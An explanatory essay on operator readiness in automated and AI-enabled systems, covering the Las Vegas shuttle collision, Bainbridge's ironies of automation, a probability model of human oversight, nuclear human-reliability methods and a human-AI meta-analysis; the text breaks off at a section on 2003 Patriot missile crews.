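# Operator readiness in AI-enabled systems: why people in the loop must be prepared, and when automation can replace them

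## What operator readiness means

Operator readiness means that a person who runs or supervises a system can do the assigned task when it arises. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Readiness matters wherever a company or regulator calls an automated system safe because somebody can step in, such as a driver, a pilot, a doctor, a soldier at a missile console, or a programmer watching a software agent. Assigning someone to step in does not ensure that they can help when needed, as a minor collision in Las Vegas showed.

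On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle bus was on its first day of carrying the public, with seven passengers and an attendant who was there to supervise it and intervene if necessary. A delivery truck ahead was backing into an alley. The shuttle slowed to a halt, as programmed, and the attendant pressed the emergency stop button as a precaution. The truck kept coming, and the attendant and passengers waved at its driver. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck it, hurting nobody. To move the shuttle or sound its horn, the attendant needed a hand-held controller, which was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*, gives the truck driver's manoeuvre and expectations as the probable cause. It also lists as a contributing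 factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Yet the operating company, Keolis, had told the federal regulator that trained attendants would be placed where they could take control if needed.

### Operators, loops and systems

An operator is a person with an assigned task in running or supervising a system, on site or remotely. The shuttle attendant was an operator, and so were the staff of the manufacturer's control centre in Lyon, who could watch the shuttle's cameras live. The network delay made steering from France unsafe, and nobody tried it. Automation, as the engineer Thomas Sheridan broadly defines it in *Automation*, is everything that computers and machines do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people would do it themselves.

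Most of the operators discussed here practise what engineers call supervisory control. Rahwan (2017) quotes Sheridan's definition in *Society-in-the-Loop*. A computer closes a control loop by itself, reading sensors, deciding, moving something in the world and reading the sensors again. One or more people outside the loop continually receive information from the computer and occasionally give it new instructions.

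A system has a human in the loop if it needs a person's input or approval before it acts, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. When the person does nothing, the first kind of system waits and the second carries on. An unready operator in the loop either delays the system or approves its actions without looking, while an unready operator on the loop lets its errors continue.

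Writers do not follow this usage consistently. Rahwan applies "human in the loop" to any automated process in which an operator handles supervision, exceptions, tuning and maintenance, which covers both arrangements. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase is now used so loosely that it provides no assurance. They attribute part of the problem to confusion between two kinds of loop. A control loop carries instructions back to the machine. In an information loop, as in "keep me in the loop", a person is told what is happening but is not expected to act. A company can put a person in an information loop and let customers assume it is a control loop. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision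 tasks. That is a demanding standard, but the result refutes the idea that adding a person can only help.

The phrase also remains in use without much content because only one of the two functions Rahwan gives the person in the loop requires readiness. That function is to catch and correct the system's misbehaviour. The other is to answer for the harm if the system misbehaves, and a person can be blamed for what a machine did without having had any chance to affect it.

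A socio-technical system is one whose results depend on people, machines and organisation acting together. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives an industrial example. An AI program reads pressure fluctuations in a pump and concludes that the pump needs replacing. Before the repair order goes out, somebody has to judge whether the pump is about to fail and whether replacing it is worth the cost. False alarms are frequent when a plant first installs such a program. The outcome depends on the program's accuracy, the checker's judgement, and whether the firm's procedure allows for a check. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) suggests that well-designed organisational practice can make up for shortcomings of the AI. Keolis made this kind of change in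 Las Vegas when it told attendants to take the controller out of storage at the start of every trip, while keeping the same software and attendants.

### The six parts of readiness

Readiness has six parts. The examples below are illustrations, each with one part absent and the rest as nearly intact as real work allows.

| Part | What the operator has | How it can be missing on its own |
|---|---|---|
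| Presence | A place from which to do the task, on site or over a working connection | The one engineer who can restart the plant gets the alarm at home and has no remote access |
| Time | Long enough to understand the situation and act | A skilled driver with eyes on the road gets control back half a second before impact |
| Competence | The skill and knowledge for this task, in current practice | An alert pilot has to land by hand after a year of automatic landings |
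| Attention | A mind on the task | A trained guard looks at a quiet screen and no longer takes it in |
| Information | Knowledge of what the machine is doing, in usable form | A crew fights a piece of software that nobody has told them about |
| Authority | Permission to intervene, and a control that carries the intervention out | A nurse sees that a pump's dose is wrong, but only a doctor may change it |

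Having extra of one part of readiness rarely makes up for lacking another. Time is the partial exception, because an operator with ten spare minutes can look up missing information, become fully alert or call someone with the necessary authority.

The Las Vegas attendant had most of the list. He was aboard, he had trained with the manufacturer's engineers, he saw the truck and he understood what was happening. He told investigators that he thought of switching to manual mode but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched company policy. So he lacked authority in both senses, the permission and the control in his hand, and fetching the control would have eaten up the time. He was perfectly ready for a different task, steering the shuttle around a parked car, which was part of his regular duties. Readiness always refers to a particular task,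 and a general statement that an operator is "trained" leaves open which task the training was for. (The Human Readiness Levels used in some engineering standards rate something else, a technology's fitness for human use.)

Other writers have drawn up similar lists. Wilson and colleagues want designers to ask who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any meaningful effect. These questions cover presence, information, time and authority, but little about the person's state. Herrmann treats review and intervention as inseparable, since seeing a fault doesn't help someone who cannot react to it. He asks for an interface that shows selected parts of the automated process, offers possible steps, and lets the operator start, finish and undo an intervention quickly. This too mostly concerns information and authority. Competence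 and attention are harder to build into an interface, and the classic account of how operators lose them is four decades old.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Most of its examples come from the process industries, where operators run continuous processes from a control room, and some come from the flight deck.

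Her argument starts with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating trouble. She admitted that figures were scarce because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. The designer who automates as much as possible also leaves people the tasks that he or she could not think how to automate. These tasks are left over, not chosen because they suit people or fit together, and often little thought has gone into supporting the person who does them.

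The leftovers fall into two groups: watching that the automatic system works, and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it does not.

Takeover, when a person takes control from the automated system, requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. After taking over, such an operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment before. When somebody has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs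 more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would never have had those skills.

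She then separated this long-term knowledge from a second kind, the operator's picture of what the process is doing now. This picture consists more of predictions and half-made decisions than of raw readings, and it takes time to form. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had that time and acts on minimal information. Even an excellent operator with full training and recent practice can therefore be unready for the first minutes after a takeover.

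Bainbridge considered watching the worse job in some ways, although it looks easier. Citing vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, she concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system has failed. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic system can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

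She also called monitoring an "impossible task", even for an alert operator, when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses the computer because human judgement was not good enough for those decisions, the operator has no clear basis for judging them.

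Bainbridge's best-known conclusion is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Operators of a system that almost never fails don't get the practice that frequent alarms would give them, so they need spells of manual control or time on simulators. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies for finding out what is wrong. Operators must also fill the gaps in written procedures, and Bainbridge found it ironic to drill people in following instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

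The paper's argument rests on other people's studies and on knowledge of control rooms. It includes no experiment of its own and no estimate of the size of any of these effects, and its last claim is qualified with "may". It does establish a mechanism and a counterintuitive prediction that readiness will tend to fall as the automation gets more reliable, unless somebody puts resources into maintaining it.

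### Four names for ways of losing readiness

Later research named the mechanisms. The vigilance decrement is the decline in watchfulness over a long quiet spell. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The out-of-the-loop problem is their combined result. An operator who takes a task back from automation does it worse than one who had kept doing it, because the returning operator has lost some skill and track of the current situation.

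Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is a different failure that can affect even a busy, alert operator. The operator either does something wrong because the machine recommended it, as when a writer accepts a spelling checker's mistaken correction, or misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Telling people to distrust the machine is a poor solution. Herrmann points out that too little trust takes extra effort and makes the whole system perform worse. Bainbridge mentions one such case, an experiment in which computer help lowered performance because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

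*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree. Everyone is better off while the automation is correct and the tree stands, but when the automation fails, the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The comparison may be too simple. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that the usual models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions and real-life observations disagree to a frustrating degree. Trained crews in real workplaces have colleagues, habits and tricks that a model of one mind processing information leaves out. The four mechanisms are best looked for in each case, without assuming that more automation brings a fixed amount of each.

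### Why a machine is seldom a simple substitute

A second line of work disputes the idea that machines can take over human jobs piece by piece while designers fix the side effects one at a time. This work revisits a 1951 report in which the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines each do better, so that designers could give each function to the better performer. Critics call the method MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It assumes that a function stays the same whether a person or a machine performs it.

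Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the assumption that machines can simply substitute for people. They argue that automation's real effects are qualitative because it transforms what people do. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, note that Bainbridge had not explicitly addressed this assumption, and they state that one part can stand in for another when the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. People and machines in a shared task interact constantly, so changing one changes the job of the other.

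Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from a study of operating rooms, in which a hospital introduced a new computerised system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure on it, the staff worked out an elaborate routine to perform before each operation. They plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to one particular window and called that window up. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, though the machine never showed it unless somebody had set it up. The new equipment worked, but it also created a task that no designer had assigned to anyone.

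Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can simply take over a person's task. They say that automating a subtask redistributes work and creates new dependencies between the people and the machine. A household robot that does many things on its own still needs someone to set its goals, monitor its progress and correct it, which takes different skills from doing the chores. Automation is supposed to free people from work and require less knowledge, but they say it tends to create new mental work, often at the wrong moments, and to require new knowledge while removing the context in which operators used to decide. They also cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to run faster or do more, so the workload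 does not fall as planned. Two of the same researchers helped repeat the warning to military buyers in Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018). That paper, *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, lists three beliefs as myths: that automation reduces the need for people, requires less training and reduces errors.

Part of the 2013 case rested on the expectation that machines would remain narrow for the foreseeable future. That expectation looks much weaker now that general-purpose AI systems handle such a wide range of work. The part about dependence applies even if machines are not narrow. A very capable system that works with people still changes what those people must know and watch, and if it cannot show them what it is doing (Woods's phrase is "strong silent automation"), greater capability makes it harder to supervise.

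But the claim is about shared work, and some work need not be shared. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that there is a good case for keeping people out of some industrial manufacturing jobs, and that even a thermostat works well alone while its surroundings stay within the range its designer assumed. Bainbridge sorted the cases largely by how much time a failure allows. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely be left for several minutes while an operator works out what is wrong, manual shutdown is usable. In between, operators can gain time with responses they rehearse often on a realistic simulator, and the machine should take any actions that will not fit into the time available. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she saw no useful role for a person. Those need a reliable automatic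 response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

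## The argument and its arithmetic

The case for operator readiness in AI-enabled systems has four premises.

1. The AI leaves some situations to people.
2. Those situations are rarer than the ones the AI handles, and often harder.
3. A person handles them only if ready.
4. Automation itself wears readiness down.

The conclusion is that operator readiness limits how reliable the whole system can be, unless somebody removes the tasks that designers leave to people after automating the rest. Bainbridge supplied most of this reasoning in 1983, without numbers. Some of the premises are much firmer than others, and simple arithmetic shows that the conclusion is too strong in one respect.

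### How firm the premises are

Whether an AI leaves any work to people depends on the system. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide from an intensive-care patient's record whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4, working alone, got 72.8% of the audits right, which leaves more than a quarter for a clinician to find and correct. Better models will leave fewer, and in a narrow enough job the number can fall to practically none, so anyone who relies on the premise that AI leaves work for people has to check it again whenever the system changes.

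The remaining situations are almost bound to be rarer, since few people would buy an AI that handed most of its work back. The claim that they are also harder is less secure. Designers leave people the cases that they could not automate, but a case that is hard for a machine may be easy for a person, as when a clerk reads a smudged address that a sorting machine has rejected. A better reason to expect difficulty is Bainbridge's, that operators often have to take over suddenly. Data on how people perform in bad conditions are scarce even in the nuclear industry, which has studied operator errors for decades. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, observe that the harsher the condition, the fewer entries the US regulator's database tends to have. (HRA is human reliability analysis, the study of how often people fail at a task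 and why.)

The third premise is circular if readiness just means being able to do the task, because then everyone who fails was unready and no evidence could count against the premise. Testing it requires assessing the six parts of readiness before the event, then checking whether operators who lack one fail more often. The premise is also too absolute, since unready people sometimes succeed through luck or improvisation. A more accurate version is that each missing part raises the chance of failure, sometimes to certainty.

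Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, describes a training exercise in which fourteen reactor crews faced the same faults in a simulator, starting with the loss of a cooling pump. No other alarm competed for the crews' attention, and the analysts could find nothing in the circumstances that should have made the fault hard to detect. No procedure required the crews to check for it at that moment, so they had to notice it themselves. One crew missed it, which the assessors blamed on poor practices and the lack of a questioning attitude. One failure in fourteen is too small a sample for an error rate, but it shows that a crew at its post, with a working alarm in front of it, can still miss a fault.

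Bainbridge gave the fourth premise a plausible mechanism, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. Practice can counter the effect, and some automation helps operators by giving them earlier warnings or clearer displays. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) describe the pessimistic case, in which a highly reliable AI and untrained, inattentive operators together produce an unplanned culture of complacency. They offer this case as an illustration, without measurements. The size of the effect matters because the argument depends on how fast readiness falls compared with how fast the AI improves.

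### A model with three probabilities

Let *p* be the chance that the AI mishandles a case, which includes handing over a case it cannot deal with. Let *q* be the chance that the operator then fails to correct it, and *r* the chance that the operator wrongly overrides a correct action.

A case can end badly in two ways. Either the AI goes wrong and the operator does not put it right, which has probability *pq*, or the AI acts correctly and the operator spoils the result, which has probability (1 − *p*)*r*. The two cannot happen in the same case, so the probabilities add:

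failure = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The numbers in this and the next two subsections are invented for illustration. Suppose the AI mishandles one case in a thousand, so *p* = 0.001, and the operator never interferes wrongly, so *r* = 0.

| Operator | *q* | Failure rate | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 100,000 cases |
| Poorly prepared | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 cases |
| Absent | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 cases |

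The system fails a hundred times as often with an absent operator as with a ready one, even though the software is the same in every row.

The formula needs *q* to be the operator's failure rate in the cases that the AI gets wrong, which can be far higher than the operator's average. For example, a ship might have an automatic camera and a human lookout who misses one vessel in a hundred over a year, but one in three in fog. If the camera also fails mainly in fog, the right *q* is close to a third, and a safety analyst who used the yearly average would understate the failure rate about thirtyfold. Multiplying the two average error rates is safe only if the person and the machine tend to fail on different cases.

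### What a better AI gains

Suppose the developers make the AI ten times better, so that *p* falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. An operator who oversees 10,000 cases a year now has about one error to correct instead of ten. With less practice and less reason to watch, the operator's *q* might rise from 0.01 to 0.1. The failure rate would then be 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, the same as before the AI improved.

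*q* need not rise exactly tenfold. If it only triples, the system still becomes about three times safer. If it rises thirtyfold, to 0.3, the better AI triples the failure rate. More generally, if *q* grows in proportion to *p*^(−*a*) as the AI improves, the failure rate changes in proportion to *p*^(1−*a*). It falls when *a* is below 1, stays the same when *a* equals 1, and rises when *a* is above 1. The dispute about the fourth premise is therefore partly about the size of *a*, which presumably differs from job to job and depends on how much the employer spends on practice.

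But *q* cannot go above 1, so an unready operator who doesn't interfere can't make the system fail more often than the AI alone would. Lost readiness can therefore cancel improvements in the AI only until *q* reaches 1. An AI with *p* = 0.00001 and nobody watching fails exactly as often as an AI with *p* = 0.001 and an operator who catches 99 of every 100 errors. The argument's conclusion overreaches because readiness limits only how much better a system can be than its AI alone, not how good the AI can become.

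How reliable the operator must be depends on the failure rate the job can tolerate, *T*. Ignoring wrong overrides, the share of errors the operator misses, *q*, must be no higher than *T*/*p*. If *T* is 0.00001 and *p* is 0.001, the operator may miss only one error in a hundred, and every part of readiness matters. If *p* is already at or below *T*, the system meets its target even if the operator catches no errors. Designers can reach that point by getting the AI to handle the remaining situations, keeping the system out of places where those situations arise, or giving it a safe automatic response such as stopping.

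By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 300,000 independent cases in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.00001, and those cases must resemble the ones the system will handle in service. A company that has tested only 3,000 cases without a failure can claim that *p* is below 0.001, but if its target is 0.00001, it still needs the operator.

### When the operator does harm

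With wrong overrides included, the operator improves the system only if *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r* is less than *p*, the failure rate of the AI alone. Rearranged, the condition is:

(1 − *p*)*r* < *p*(1 − *q*)

The left side is the harm the operator does by overriding correct actions, and the right side is the benefit of correcting errors. When errors are rare, the operator has few to correct, so the harm can exceed the benefit even when *r* is very small.

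An operator who wrongly overrides one correct action in 2,000 has *r* = 0.0005. With the original AI (*p* = 0.001, *q* = 0.01), the failure rate is about 0.00051, roughly half that of the AI alone. With the improved AI (*p* = 0.0001, *q* = 0.1), the failure rate is again about 0.00051, but the AI alone would fail at a rate of 0.0001, so the system now fails about five times as often with the operator as without one.

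Automation bias raises *q* and too little trust raises *r*, so changing how much operators trust the machine often lowers one and raises the other. To lower both, operators need to get better at telling the machine's good actions from its bad ones, which takes competence and information.

### SPAR-H: how nuclear analysts estimate *q*

Nuclear engineers have long estimated a quantity close to *q* called the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a given task when the task arises. One widely used method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis). Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and described it in the 2005 report NUREG/CR-6883.

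The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do about it), action (carrying out the response), or both. Diagnosis has a base error rate of 0.01 and action a base rate of 0.001. The analyst then rates eight "performance shaping factors": available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 when conditions are normal. Multiplying the base rate by all eight multipliers gives the error probability. For a task with both parts, the analyst adds the two results.

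These are the main settings for the three factors closest to a person's own readiness:

| Factor | Setting | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate | Failure certain | Failure certain |
| | Barely adequate | × 10 | × 10 |
| | Extra | × 0.1 | × 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low (under six months) | × 10 | × 3 |
| | High | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit | Failure certain | Failure certain |
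| | Degraded | × 5 | × 5 |

The analyst sets the probability of failure to 1 if the available time is rated inadequate or the operator is rated unfit, regardless of the ratings for other factors such as training and display design. Time is inadequate when nobody could do the task before it is too late, and an operator is unfit when incapacitated by illness or another condition.

For a worked example, suppose an alarm sounds in a control room and the operator has to find the cause and start a standby pump. An operator in normal condition, with normal time and training, has an error probability of 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. Now put in someone six weeks into the job and tired from a long shift. (Nuclear licensing and staffing rules exist partly to prevent this.) The training is low and the fitness degraded, so:

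- diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5
- action: 0.001 × 3 × 5 = 0.015
- total: 0.515

The tired beginner fails about half the time, 47 times as often as the normal operator. If an automatic system left this task to a person once in a thousand cases, replacing the normal operator with the tired beginner would raise the failure rate from 0.000011 to 0.000515, with no change to the machine.

If the time were also barely adequate, the diagnosis figure would become 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 5, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore uses a correction when three or more factors are worse than normal. The error probability becomes *bM* / (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1), where *b* is the base rate and *M* is the product of the multipliers. Here *M* is 500, so the error probability for diagnosis alone is about 0.83.

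Extra time also reduces errors. A highly trained operator with extra time has a diagnosis error rate of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005, a twentieth of the normal rate. The extra time cuts the rate tenfold, while the training halves it. Designers who can slow a failure down may therefore prevent more errors that way than by adding another training course.

SPAR-H covers only some of what readiness requires. Time and competence have their own factors, and information appears under procedures and ergonomics. Attention is covered mostly by the fitness factor, which includes fatigue and distraction. SPAR-H has no separate factor for presence or authority, perhaps because it assumes a staffed control room whose operators are allowed to work the controls. An analyst who applied it to a remote supervisor of driverless machines would have to add both.

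The multipliers also look more exact than they are. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, point out that NUREG/CR-6883 does not clearly explain where its multipliers come from. Most are based on THERP, an older handbook method whose figures rest partly on expert judgement. SPAR-H also multiplies the factors as if they were independent, although a beginner needs more time than an expert and so is more likely to run out of it. A SPAR-H result is useful for comparing a ready operator with an unready one in the same plant, but much less reliable as a forecast of how often either will fail.

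### The method's replacement

The successor to SPAR-H is IDHEAS-ECA, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) set out for the NRC in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. NRC slides announced a plan to "gradually replace SPAR-H with IDHEAS-ECA". The change is not complete, as the NRC's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), has sections on both methods.

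IDHEAS-ECA separates cases where operators run out of time without making a mistake from cases where they have enough time but make one. The analyst considers five kinds of mistake: failures in detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the action, and coordinating between teams. The method then adjusts the probabilities for the circumstances, as SPAR-H does, but with many more distinctions.

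IDHEAS-ECA handles time much better than SPAR-H, where the analyst chooses from a few settings. It compares the range of times that crews need with the range of times that the situation allows, and calculates how often crews would need more time than they have. Chang reports that crews vary a great deal. In one set of simulator experiments, slow crews at the 95th percentile could take up to six times as long as the median crew. If the median crew needs five minutes, then at that spread one crew in twenty needs half an hour or more. An engineer who tested the procedure only on an average crew could easily conclude that ten minutes was a generous allowance. The variation seems to be largest for control-room actions that take less than about 20 minutes. Takeovers from automation often have to be much quicker than that, though reactor crews may be a poor guide to drivers or pilots.

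The new method also has problems. NRC staff tried it on several of the operator failures that matter most in the agency's plant risk models. According to Smith (2025), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, the results included recommendations for improving the method and its guidance. Chang reports that some circumstances have ten levels of severity, and that the analysts could not confidently choose between them. They were also unsure when they could leave failures of understanding and decision-making out of the calculation. The guidance did not make clear how to credit an operator who notices and corrects a mistake, or how to state the uncertainty in the final figure. Two competent analysts could therefore give the same operator quite different values of *q*.

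Its data also come mostly from conventional reactors, while the newest designs are more automated. Radziszewski and Sakurahara searched for studies published between 2020 and 2025 that quantified human error in microreactors, which are very small nuclear plants, and found eight. Only one used a formal method for estimating human reliability. It applied SPAR-H's base error rates without adjusting them for training, time, fitness or anything else, in effect assuming that the operators would be normally ready.

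To see how much the shortage of data matters, the two researchers built a simplified version of the calculation and ran it on invented data structured like the real database. The upper end of the estimated error probability was about two to four times the lower end. Where fewer than three data entries supported an important condition, the ratio could reach five to ten. These figures are only a rough guide to the real method, but they are a reason for an engineer with an estimated *q* of 0.01 for an unfamiliar automated plant to check whether the safety case would still hold if *q* were several times higher.

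### A single factor for people, machine and organisation

The nuclear methods put readiness into the probability of each human action. Flehmig and colleagues propose a factor that applies to the risk as a whole. They start from a standard definition of risk as a list of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and a set of consequences. In front of this list they place a number called socio-technical alignment, or STA:

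*R* = STA × {(scenario, likelihood, consequences)}

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together well enough to reduce the risk. A value of 1 has no effect, and above 1 the misfit increases the risk. The value depends on three components. The technical component includes how well the developers have explained the AI's task and limits. The human component covers competence, relevant knowledge and trust in the system, and the organisational component covers safety culture and training. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1, so excellent technology cannot make up for untrained operators.

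The test case is a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, known as bunkering. Escaped hydrogen can burn once its concentration in the air passes the lower flammability limit. An AI system predicts whether the gas will pass that limit in 200 seconds. Its warning gives control room operators time to trigger safety barriers and prevent an automatic emergency shutdown. If the gas passes the limit anyway, the shutdown system should act by itself, so an accident can happen only if that system also fails.

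Flehmig and colleagues compared a basic design with one that adds two components, one to monitor the AI and one to check its input data. With the second design, operators have two automatic sources that may contradict each other or the operators' own judgement. If nobody has explained the monitor to them, or the procedures don't cover a disagreement, they may hesitate or ignore a correct warning. In the earlier model, the extra components lower *p* and may raise *q*, so overall risk could rise or fall. A conventional analysis would credit the second design with fewer missed warnings and therefore lower risk, and it can miss the effect on operators if it counts only component failures.

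The reasoning is sound, but the STA value is uncalibrated. Flehmig and colleagues do not specify what function combines the three components, how to weight them, or how to measure them, and they did not calculate an STA value for either hydrogen design. They acknowledge that the case is not a formal validation and that suitable data may be hard to get. They write that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction", which leaves unclear how a value such as 1.4 would change a list of scenarios.

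If the sign did mean ordinary multiplication, the upper limit of 2 would be hard to defend, because the worst possible misalignment would only double the risk, whereas an absent operator raised it a hundredfold in the example above. Multiplying could also count the same problem twice, since a careful estimate of a scenario's likelihood already includes the chance that the operator fails. Flehmig and colleagues accept that ordinary risk equations can include these effects implicitly, but worry that analysts will overlook them there. For now, STA works better as a reminder to ask about training and procedures whenever engineers add a safety component than as a quantity in a safety case.

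### Do people make the results worse?

The argument so far assumes that a ready operator is worth having. The broadest evidence against that assumption comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues cite. The review covers 74 papers, selected from 5,126 screened, that reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Those papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

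To combine results from very different tasks, the review used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). This loss is small by the usual conventions, but it held up when the researchers removed outliers or left out any single paper. On average, an employer would therefore have had better results by using only the stronger of the two.

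The average combines two opposite effects. Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI alone was better (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so a plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

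Two tasks from one of the included studies show the pattern. Both used the same kind of interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The model can be used to estimate roughly how often people corrected the AI's errors and overturned its right answers. The AI's error rate, *p*, is 0.27 in both tasks. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also overturned some of its right answers. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they fixed. If they corrected a third of the AI's errors, for instance, they must have overturned about 18% of its right answers to end up at 69%. Since the AI was equally accurate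 in both tasks, the difference came from people's skill at each task.

Such losses are likely to become more common. The experiments predate the much stronger AI systems of the past three years, and if the same pattern holds, a human reviewer of ordinary decisions is likely to lower the average score on every task where AI comes to outperform people. The usual remedies, showing people an explanation of the AI's answer or its level of confidence, made no significant difference to the results.

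The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against keeping an operator for emergencies. Participants typically judged one case after another with an AI that was often wrong, rather than watching a reliable system for months and then having to act once. The review needed separate scores for people and for AI, so it excluded any task that one of them could not do alone, and the tasks an AI leaves to people are often of that kind. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers caution that laboratory tasks may not represent real workplaces. They found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, which means the gain of 0.64 may be too high, but found none in the comparison that showed a loss.

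Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth including people who lower the average score if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. The model can include this by weighting each kind of failure by the harm it does. Suppose an uncorrected AI error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, as might be true of a collision compared with an unnecessary stop. The operator is then worth having if (1 − *p*)*r* is less than 100 × *p*(1 − *q*), so the rate of wrong overrides can be 100 times higher than if the two failures were equally harmful before the operator does more harm than good. That limit is lower if overriding the machine is itself dangerous.

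Employers can also stop asking people to review everything. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided the task in advance, giving some parts to the AI and others to the person. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far too uncertain to demonstrate a gain. Chatrath and colleagues tested a related arrangement for clinical audits, in which a rule either accepts an agent's finished audit or sends it to a clinician. For the audits that nobody reviews, *q* is 1 and *r* is 0, so the arrangement works only if the rule sends the right audits to the clinician.

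The AI's accuracy was a poor guide to how much human work was needed. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the audits and another model, Sonnet 5, in 72.5%. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the system built on GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its audits to a clinician, while the one built on Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%, or 96 fewer per thousand.

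## The Patriot missile crews of 2003

The crew of a Patriot battery, a US Army unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied jets, killing three airmen.

### What the crew could control

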